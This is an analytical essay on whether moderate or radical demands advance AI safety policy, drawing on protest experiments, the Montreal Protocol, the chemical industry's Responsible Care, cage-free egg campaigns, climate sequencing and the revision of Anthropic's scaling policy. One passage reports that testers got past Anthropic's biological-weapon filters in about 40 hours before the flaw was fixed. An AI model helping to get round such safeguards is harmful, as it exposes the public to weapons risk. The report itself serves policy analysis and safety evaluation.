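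In the animal rights experiment, radical demands considerably reduced support for the group that made them. Support averaged 2.53 when the group asked for something radical and 4.46 when it asked for something moderate. Radical tactics reduced support less, from 3.94 to 2.99. The radical demands brought the group's moderate allies no clear benefit.

Simpson and colleagues pointed out that their design favoured contrast, because participants read about the two groups one right after the other. With more time in between, people's dislike of the radicals might spread to the moderates. The moderates' opponents might also try to make the two look like one group.

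In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect in one study and no overall effect in another. In the first, 485 people in Britain read a made-up newspaper article about two groups protesting against a university's decision to cut environmentally friendly food at its events. Support for the peaceful group averaged 4.12 out of 7 when the other group harassed people and injured a security guard, and 3.36 when both were peaceful, a difference of half a standard deviation. In the second study, 455 Americans read about protests against fracking, and the peaceful group gained no significant support from having a violent ally. It did gain support among people who already sympathised with the cause, though the evidence that they reacted differently from everyone else was weak. The violent group lost support compared with the peaceful one.

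Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations). His sample was big enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the original but not one as small as Simpson's, so a small benefit from radical tactics is still plausible. Both of Dasch's studies varied only tactics, so neither tested the effect of radical demands.

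There is more evidence that radicals harm themselves. In six experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protest made people identify less with causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. A radical message can also put people off without any protest. In *Moderate vs. Radical NGOs*, Espinosa and Treich (2021) gave people arguments either for treating farm animals better or for giving up animal products. Both kinds weakened people's justifications for eating meat, but there were signs that the arguments for giving up animal products made people less willing to act for animals.

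Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 Britons before and after the campaign group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, London's orbital motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. They did not become more supportive of climate policies, and among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, greater awareness tended to go with less support for those policies.

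The UN climate conference COP27 took place in the same fortnight, and people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both groups. Social Change Lab replied that news of the conference should also have produced a link with support for climate policies, and none appeared. That answer is reasonable, but the result is awkward for advocates, because the protest may have increased support for a moderate organisation without increasing support for the policies both groups wanted.

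### Levin's objection to the Overton window

Advocates often defend strong demands by saying that they shift the Overton window. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argued in 2024 that this metaphor obscures the risk of backfire. A bad demand could in principle narrow the window, but the metaphor makes that hard to imagine because people trying to open a window don't usually shut it by accident.

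Levin suggested two other models. One is poisoning the well, where a radical proposal makes its proponents, their allies and their ideas look unreasonable. The other is a ratchet, where small wins are hard to reverse and leave less to ask for next time. He thought policymakers with little time rely heavily on signs of credibility and consensus, so they would react badly to strange demands. He also said he knew of little systematic evidence either way, and asked for some.

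The experiments support Levin's view of people who make radical proposals, who clearly lose support. The results point the other way for their moderate allies, who gained a little support or were unaffected. But each experiment presented two groups with different names and different behaviour. AI safety is a small field, and outsiders may not tell its groups apart. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that break an international ban on large training runs. Levin regularly heard people cite this as an extreme idea. Sometimes it seemed to make milder proposals look reasonable, and sometimes people took it as a reason not to listen to "doomers". Often they took it as a sign that these advocates are socially clumsy and don't understand how politics works.

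The Overton window explains the results no better than Levin's pictures do. If strong demands widened the window, asking for an end to fossil fuels within a year should have made the moderate climate group's aims look less radical, but in Simpson's experiment it made almost no difference. The test isn't quite fair, though, because the moderate group mainly wanted to educate the public and prepare communities for climate change. The experiment didn't test whether a one-year ban made a 15-year phase-out look reasonable, which would be closer to the situation AI advocates face when one group wants a pause and another wants audits.

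Experiments on AI have so far looked at warnings more than demands. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about nearer problems such as bias and misinformation. This is mildly reassuring for advocates who speak openly about extreme risks, but the participants didn't have to decide whether to support a pause.

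Levin's ratchet works through institutions, so experiments on individuals can't easily test it. His example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. The order gave a government office authority to collect this information, and Levin expected later governments to find it easier to expand that authority than to create it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so at least that step was easy to reverse.

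Most subjects in these experiments answered one or two requests as private individuals, with little at stake. Companies have competitors and investors to think about, legislators have parties and voters, and both deal repeatedly with the same advocates. People who knew Washington disagreed with Levin about how legislators behave. One had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none complained that people's ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand why something couldn't happen. The survey was informal, and policymakers may not say, or even know, what puts them off.

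Another commenter argued that Congress now passes so few bills that the ones it passes tend to be large, and that small proposals often pass as additions to must-pass bills. Foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face both assume that a small request is easier to grant than a large one. A modest AI measure's chances in Congress may depend less on what advocates asked for the year before than on whether they can attach it to a larger bill.

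## What happened in other industries

The history of other industries can show how a company or a legislature changes over ten or twenty years, which experiments on individuals can't. Four cases support different conclusions: the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, the chemical industry's own Responsible Care programme, campaigns against keeping hens in cages, and climate policy.

### The Montreal Protocol

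Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the 1970s scientists began to warn that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments were slow to act. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's overview, *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, the Vienna Convention of 1985 set up cooperation but didn't require countries to take concrete action. The Montreal Protocol set the first limits two years later. Developed countries had to cut their CFC consumption to 20% below its 1986 level by 1994 and 50% below by 1998.

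Governments then tightened the treaty repeatedly:

| Meeting | What governments agreed |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Developed countries would end CFCs by 2000 and developing countries by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Developed countries would end CFCs by 1996 and start phasing out HCFCs, a milder substitute, from 2004 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Developing countries would phase out HCFCs too |
| Kigali, 2016 | Countries would cut back HFCs, a later substitute that warms the climate |

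*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the Montreal Protocol with halting 99% of world production of these chemicals. The EPA expects the ozone layer to recover fully around mid-century.

In the 2023 debate over responsible scaling policies, simeon_c asked for an example from any industry of a weak first version that became ambitious within five years. The Montreal Protocol is one, although it was a binding treaty from the start rather than a set of company policies.

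The treaty's design probably helped. The original text (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989) required governments to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years thereafter, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. Supporters of tougher limits therefore knew when other governments would have to consider them, and that a new expert report would be available. The treaty also lets governments speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers, and those changes automatically bind every country that has ratified it.

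But the 50% cut was a compromise. The American government entered the negotiations wanting to phase out CFCs almost completely, while European governments wanted much smaller cuts. A strong demand may have helped produce the modest limits of 1987, so the case doesn't clearly support making modest demands first.

The scientific findings also became more alarming after the treaty was signed. DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, told Congress in 1987 that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to the Senate that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. According to the timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs in February 1988, and the chairman refused in March. That same month, a scientific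 panel announced that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3%. Three weeks after its refusal, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available. The senators' demand had not changed, so the new evidence is a more likely cause of the reversal than the way they asked.

DuPont could also afford to change its position. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argued that the company's economic interests helped shape the treaty, along with the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and promising alternatives were emerging. International limits offered DuPont and a few other producers a new, more profitable market, because customers who could no longer buy CFCs would need substitutes.

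The limits were tightened quickly, but the first ones took a long time to arrive. INSEAD (2026), summarising a business-school case, says DuPont wavered for nearly two decades before its decision in 1988. AI advocates could easily copy the review clause, but the substitutes would be harder to copy because a developer that stops training more capable models has no obvious replacement to sell at a higher price.

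### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

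The codes specified what companies had to do but not what results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to work continually on reducing its waste but could decide how much to cut. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the association didn't require outside checks. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

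In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires factories to file, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

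Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members didn't improve faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were fairly confident that the programme had not sped up improvement, but less sure that it had slowed it. However, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

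The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. If so, the public was paying less attention to the members, whose progress had not sped up.

By contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or 2.99 a year for every 100 plants. They studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which they assumed influenced whether a company joined but not how many accidents its plants had. That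 assumption is open to doubt, because a company under scrutiny for pollution may become more careful about everything. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% if the underlying accident rate was the same.

A voluntary programme may well do more to prevent accidents than to reduce routine pollution, because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its steady emissions mostly harm other people. AI companies similarly have more reason to prevent failures that would embarrass them or lose them customers than to prevent harms that nobody could trace back to them.

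### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox thought that self-regulation needed penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They pointed to the American nuclear industry, whose own safety body was backed by the government regulator. Twice, the body passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry took some of this advice. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, after some initial resistance, the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining companies that fell short. Supporters of modest first steps hope for this sort of tightening, but it took about 15 years, with outside certification becoming mandatory only in 2005.

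King thought the reforms had helped, because members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But he published that finding in 2005, so it is of little use for judging the effect of mandatory certification after that. Later researchers looked at emissions and accidents directly. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents.

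One likely explanation is that an auditor can only check a company against the standard it has signed. If the standard requires a waste-reduction programme without specifying how much waste to cut, a company can pass the audit and pollute as much as before. The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, still runs the scheme. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so we can't tell how much of the 6% is due to the programme. Advocates of outside audits for AI companies should probably care as much about what the auditors measure as about whether audits happen.

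Some evidence suggests a substitute effect. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. King also concluded that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. If the public and investors relaxed while members' emissions fell no faster than before, the programme gave the industry some goodwill it hadn't earned, at least on pollution.

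In 1990, a year after the voluntary Responsible Care programme began, Congress amended the Clean Air Act and ordered regulators to write new accident-prevention rules for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. The programme didn't prevent new regulation, though Congress might have gone further without it.

### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups have made a much narrower request, asking food companies to stop using eggs from caged hens by a stated date. By 2024, the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups, had counted nearly 2,600 pledges to do so. Companies had kept 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2023, according to The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024). A year later the figure was 92%, out of 1,147 companies whose deadlines had passed, according to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* (2025). Both articles reprint the coalition's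 press releases.

These percentages slightly overstate the campaign's success because they leave out pledges that haven't come due and count a small restaurant chain the same as a large supermarket. The share of hens living outside cages is a better measure. In the United States it was 45.7% in August 2025, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) puts it at 48%, up from 10% a decade earlier. That is a large increase for one decade, but more than half of American hens were still in cages.

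The campaigners keep up the pressure after a company signs by tracking pledges and publishing fulfilment reports or report cards (Faunalytics, *Tactics In Practice*). In October 2025 the Open Wing Alliance (2025) ranked global companies from "Early Birds" to "Bad Eggs", depending on whether they were honouring their promises. Responsible Care's members, by contrast, assessed themselves and reported to their own trade association. The egg pledges are also easier to check, because the test is whether a company still buys eggs from caged hens after its deadline.

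The pledges don't seem to have hindered legislation. BriefGlance counts eleven states that ban the production or sale of eggs from caged hens. Californians voted to restrict cages in 2008, before most of the pledges, and voted for a stricter law in 2018, after hundreds of companies had promised to switch. The pledges may even have helped, since a company that has already paid to change its suppliers has little reason to oppose a law that makes its competitors do the same. But some companies probably kept their promises because state law left them little choice, so the campaigners can't take credit for the whole switch to cage-free eggs.

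### Would corporate campaigns work on AI companies?

Jamie Harris, who has researched social movements, argued in *Corporate campaigns work* (2023) that AI safety advocates should learn from this record. Harris wrote that negotiating with companies, and campaigning publicly against those that refuse, has changed corporate behaviour in several industries and could do so in AI. Advocates can also win a concession this way without a majority in Congress or the president's signature.

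The main objection is that these campaigns succeed when compliance is cheap relative to profit. Eggs are a small part of what a hotel chain spends, and it can add the extra cost to the price of breakfast without most guests noticing. A week of bad publicity could easily cost it more. For a leading AI developer, slowing down means delaying the product it earns its money from while its rivals carry on. Protesters outside its office seem unlikely to cost it nearly as much.

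Many of the animal welfare groups that campaign for cage-free eggs also ask companies to sign the Better Chicken Commitment, which requires slower-growing breeds and more space for chickens raised for meat. Meeting it costs companies considerably more than switching to cage-free eggs, and progress has been much slower. The campaigners, their methods and many of the companies are the same, so the cost probably explains a good part of the difference.

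Campaigns could still help advocates win AI safety measures that require little of a developer, such as protecting employees who raise safety concerns or publishing test results by a fixed date. The egg campaigns suggest that these requests should be narrow and easy to check, and that advocates should keep checking after a company agrees. But a campaign that wins these modest requests still depends on a step effect to achieve more.

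### Climate policy: making the strong measure cheaper first

Some climate policy researchers think governments can get around the cost problem by making compliance cheaper before they require it. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, observed that California and the European Union supported clean energy first and put a price on carbon emissions later. Early support makes later limits easier to pass because it creates companies that gain from strict limits and will lobby for them, and because it lowers the price of the technology everyone else will need to comply.

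Pahle and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency*, used Germany and California to study how early policies can make stricter ones possible later. They identified several barriers to strict policy, including its cost, how that cost is distributed, weak institutions, and the temptation to leave the work to other countries. An early policy helps if it lowers one of these barriers. On this view, small measures have no general tendency to lead to bigger ones, and an advocate should be able to say which barrier a given measure would lower.

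California is a good example of the theory working. The state required utilities to buy more renewable power in 2002 and set a limit on its total emissions in 2006. In 2010 oil companies paid for a ballot measure to suspend the limit. Investors in clean energy helped pay for the campaign against the measure, and more than 60% of voters rejected it.

But sequencing is slow, even where it works. Germany's first law guaranteeing a price for renewable electricity took effect in 1991. The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005, and Germany's own carbon price on heating and transport fuels began in 2021, thirty years after that first law. Meanwhile, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose to more than 60% above their 1990 level.

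New supporters can also be too weak to protect a policy. In 2022 Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy, and much of the investment that followed went to districts with Republican representatives. In July 2025 a Republican Congress sharply cut the subsidies, although according to the theory those representatives should have defended them. Three years may have been too short for the new industries to gain political strength. If so, anyone hoping to use this approach on AI has to assume that more than three years are available.

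Neither asking for too much nor asking for too little obviously caused the delay on climate change. The climate treaty of 1992 gave developed countries only a loose aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but the United States never ratified it. Months before governments agreed on the protocol, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Fossil fuels were much more central to that economy than CFCs had been, and in the 1990s nobody had a cheap replacement for them.

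The nearest AI equivalent of a clean-energy subsidy might be public money for safety research and independent testing. It could make precautions cheaper, and testing firms would have a commercial interest in laws that require tests. A bill to fund this work would also be fairly easy to pass. But a few testing firms probably could never match the political influence of the companies they test.

### How far the cases carry over

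The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can turn a modest limit into a ban within a few years, and Responsible Care shows that an industry can calm the public without cutting pollution any faster. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often either outcome occurs.

People also choose their examples knowing how they turned out. The Montreal Protocol is famous because it succeeded. Tobacco is a much less encouraging example of starting with modest steps. Cigarette companies promised in 1954 to support research into smoking and health, then resisted regulation for decades.

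It is hard to separate the causes even within a single case. Between 1987 and 1992, the ozone treaty had a review clause, evidence of ozone loss was growing, and a dominant manufacturer had alternative products to sell. We can't observe what would have happened without one of these factors. The review clause might have achieved little if scientists had found nothing new, and it is the only one of the three that advocates could have written into the treaty.

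A bigger difference from AI is that people could mostly see these harms while there was still time to reduce them. Scientists measured the loss of ozone over the Northern Hemisphere in 1988, and the layer is now recovering. King and Lenox could tell that Responsible Care wasn't working because a law already required factories to report their emissions, and they noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Climate change is a partial exception because some of the damage will last for centuries, and governments have handled it worst. A serious but limited attack carried out with an AI system's help might warn governments as Bhopal warned the chemical industry. But if the first clear sign of danger is a system that nobody can shut down, governments would have no later chance to tighten the rules.

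## AI companies' voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2026

Responsible scaling policies are the fullest trial so far of accommodating the AI industry's pace. METR and Karnofsky asked companies for promises the companies were willing to make, and hoped governments would later turn those promises into law. By early 2026, twelve companies had published such policies, but Anthropic, which had published the first, had withdrawn its most demanding promise.

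### The planned route from promises to law

Karnofsky described the plan in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example of an if-then commitment was for a model that could coach an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur would have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, and with the model's help might have a better than 10% chance of succeeding. If a model could do this, its developer would have to make sure that determined users couldn't get such advice from it, and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal its weights. A developer that couldn't do both would have to hold the model back, and would probably have to pause development earlier, when tests showed that its models were close to having this ability.

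He expected companies to spend a year or two publishing such commitments and finding out which tests and safeguards were practical. Standards bodies and outside auditors would then get involved, and perhaps two years after the essay, legislators could start writing the proven commitments into law. He didn't think voluntary promises would keep a company from racing towards a large commercial opportunity, and he wanted the eventual law to be stricter than anything companies would choose for themselves.

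In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky looked back on what he had hoped to achieve in 2023. He listed three goals:

- Urgency: a company that had publicly tied a capability to a safeguard would work hard to have the safeguard ready, if only to avoid embarrassment.
- A testbed for regulation: legislators would find it easier to require a safeguard that companies already used or had endorsed.
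- Common knowledge: as companies tested their models and published the results, people would come to agree on how dangerous the models were and what to do about it.

Karnofsky never counted on companies pausing voluntarily, and he didn't want careful developers to slow down alone while others raced ahead. METR's original proposal therefore included an escape clause for developers with reckless rivals. A developer that used it would have to keep working with governments on limits that would bind all developers, including itself. Karnofsky now thinks the clause assumed too much by relying on tests to show the danger clearly and on policymakers to be ready to act when they did.

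Wildeford (2025), in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, described a second route to enforcement that needs no new legislation. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most AI developers adopt a safeguard, a developer that hasn't could lose a lawsuit after an accident. Wildeford also compared AI policies to the voluntary standards that airlines adopted before regulators made them compulsory. He acknowledged that aviation had decades to make this transition and that AI may not.

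The first part of Karnofsky's plan went roughly as he had hoped. Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed with similar policies. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised world leaders to set risk thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. California, New York and the European Union then adopted rules, covered in the next section, that require developers to have safety policies.

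The voluntary commitments were a step toward law, though a small one. Legislators adopted the least burdensome part of the companies' policies, which was having a policy and publishing it. Karnofsky wrote that no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. He had also learned that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down. He still expects law to follow company practice, but mainly for practices that don't slow companies down.

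### What Anthropic promised, and what it changed

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) around "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level paired a degree of capability with the safeguards it required. Anthropic committed to pausing development or delaying release whenever its models' capabilities advanced faster than it could put those safeguards in place.

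As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic's escape clause at first let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless rival seemed about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then urge the American government to regulate.

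On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which changed much more:

| | Earlier versions | RSP v3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready in time | Anthropic would pause, subject to the escape clause | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic's own commitments, often loosely defined | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at a later safety level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
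| Plans for future safety work | Standards for later levels | A public "roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |
| Reporting on risk | Mainly documents about individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, which can cover models that Anthropic only uses internally |

Anthropic didn't weaken the protections it already had, and it promised to try to match any rival whose safeguards were clearly more effective, if it could do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, noted that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might weaken if rivals didn't follow, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

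In the terms of the race models, this is a bit like switching from a strategy that starts with SAFE and then copies its rival to one that starts with UNSAFE and then copies. If every company adopted the second strategy, each could wait indefinitely for another to choose SAFE first.

### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for a new policy the next month, and led the work on it. He gives a detailed inside account of how the old policy affected the company, though he is defending a decision he helped make.

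Karnofsky considers defences against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get a model to break its rules, a partial success. Anthropic needed strong defences to meet its third safety level, ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models added little risk of chemical or biological attacks. Its researchers developed filters that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Other staff had to build the filters into the product, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and persuade partner companies to run them too. Karnofsky doubts that all this would have happened without a public goal that the leadership supported. He is less sure that it was the best use of so much effort.

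Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that a determined person could still jailbreak any model in about ten hours. An Anthropic employee pointed out that Habryka's example concerned a chemical weapon, which the filters weren't meant to cover at the time. A member of the team behind the example agreed, but said the team had later got past the biological filters too, in roughly 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic had then fixed the weakness. Forty hours isn't much for someone willing to spend months on a weapon, although repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice. The RSP clearly made Anthropic try harder, but it's less clear how much that improved safety.

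Karnofsky thinks the policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. But he fears the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what the policy required. Some thought they had to stop even a skilled colleague with authorised access from taking the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

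The later safety levels caused the most trouble. People generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once its models could, for example, greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would reach such capabilities within two years. The research institute RAND has written that the strongest level of protection isn't currently possible. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the requirement in time except pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

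An unreachable target didn't make people work harder. Staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. The target also put pressure on Anthropic's judgement of its own models, because declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders can't easily check that.

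If-then commitments depend on honest judgments about whether the "if" condition has been met, and Karnofsky's account suggests that such judgments are harder to get when the required response is harsher. Testers independent of the company would reduce this problem. Anthropic's new policy requires outside review only when a model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted its risk report. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic wanted regular reviews sooner and had already started one, but didn't want to be bound to them before finding competent reviewers without conflicts of interest.

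### The grey zone

Karnofsky's most important argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after studies that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

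METR's escape clause assumed that developers would reach a recognisable line, where they could tell governments that the danger was immediate and expect to be heard. If the grey zone lasts for years, a company that pauses on entering it has no convincing evidence of immediate danger. Karnofsky expects that policymakers would think it was giving a false alarm, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He also thinks a company in the lead can more credibly propose that everyone slow down. He says he can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but can't describe them well enough to promise a pause in advance.

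The grey zone weakens the case for one developer pausing alone, but it doesn't show that the developer should be allowed to continue. That depends on who has the burden of proof, as Miotti argued in 2023. If the evidence can remain unclear for years, a rule that requires proof of danger before stopping companies would let them continue all that time, whereas a rule that requires evidence of safety would stop them. Anthropic recommends something closer to the second rule for the whole industry. It thinks developers should have to make a strong argument that their most capable models won't cause a catastrophe, but it no longer promises to hold itself to this if others don't.

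These reasons all rest on Karnofsky's view that companies should be asked for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He worries that burdensome rules with modest benefits will hamper the people who care most about safety, tempt others to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose, and make safety unpopular. This alienation would start inside the company. He would accept far more pain if voters and politicians wanted AI treated like nuclear power, but he doesn't think they do.

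He also says he doesn't assume that disaster is almost certain unless safety improves dramatically. Someone who holds the threshold view of risk could accept everything he reports about Anthropic and still conclude that the new policy achieves little.

### Broken trust

Karnofsky was frustrated that people treated Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy as binding, since he had always expected to revise it. But Habryka says the company's employees told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. He quoted Hubinger, who told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that anyone who missed them couldn't have read the document. Hubinger replied that he had been describing what the policy required, not claiming that it would never change.

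That distinction is hard to accept, because the critic had asked when Anthropic would pause, and a company that can rewrite the conditions whenever they become inconvenient hasn't answered that question. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks the new policy is better, conceded that he and many colleagues had made the early commitments sound much more rigid than they turned out to be, and deserved criticism for it.

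In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic was right to admit it wouldn't keep its promises, but should still face consequences for breaking them. People had chosen jobs and decided whether to support the company based partly on what its employees said. The old escape clause applied only if a rival reached a dangerous threshold first, whereas Anthropic is now prepared to be the first to reach it. Mowshowitz thinks the company no longer has any commitments, only stated intentions.

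He also objected to Karnofsky's complaint about the angry reaction. An RSP has no fines or inspectors, so the main deterrent to breaking it is that people will be angry. Karnofsky says he would have argued for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known that people would treat every loosening as dishonourable. Advocates can't avoid a trade-off, because forgiving a company for dropping a promise makes its next promise mean less, while refusing to forgive it gives other companies a reason to promise less.

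Mowshowitz has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to do so later. This contradicts Hubinger's original argument for asking companies to accept strict terms for future models. Hubinger was right that companies would agree, but by the time those models arrived, the profits were immediate, and keeping the promise had become as expensive as pausing would have been at the start.

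Williams and Freund also disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They changed their minds after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have left it behind and less able to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the dangers.

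Their comparison depends on their belief that Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting, and that Anthropic would continue to evaluate itself. They also thought a company that blames competition for its retreat should push much harder for regulation that binds its competitors. Nine months later, Amodei asked Congress for a power to halt dangerous models. His request fits the step effect that supporters of RSPs had hoped for, but he made it after Anthropic had given up on a voluntary pause, so the modest measure's failure may have contributed as much as its success.

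### Did if-then commitments displace something better?

Habryka's larger complaint is that seeking conditional promises drew advocates away from asking governments directly to slow AI development. He recalls that people worried about AI had to choose between the two around 2023, and says most chose to seek promises from companies and governments. He estimates that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went into plans of that kind, including organisations such as METR that test models for dangerous capabilities. He considers this a huge waste because the tests never produced clear thresholds and companies didn't follow through on the consequences they had promised.

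He thinks the effort should have gone into explaining the danger to policymakers and asking for measures that take effect at once, such as making developers liable for harm, taxing AI chips, requiring extensive audits and stopping the construction of data centres. He wanted a series of measures that would each slow AI down somewhat and make further slowing easier. This was also incremental governance, but with much more demanding steps. He wasn't arguing for a sudden pause in 2023, which he thinks was never feasible.

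Other participants challenged Habryka's figures. METR replied that only two or three of its employees had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety before joining. Another commenter listed fourteen METR employees who had been part of the field for years. Both statements could be true, since some of the fourteen had been students, grant-makers or part-time researchers. Karnofsky added that testing for dangerous capabilities began before if-then commitments and is useful without them. Habryka later lowered a related estimate, attributing perhaps 15% to 20% of Anthropic's work to the RSP. Some effort certainly moved, but nobody has measured how much.

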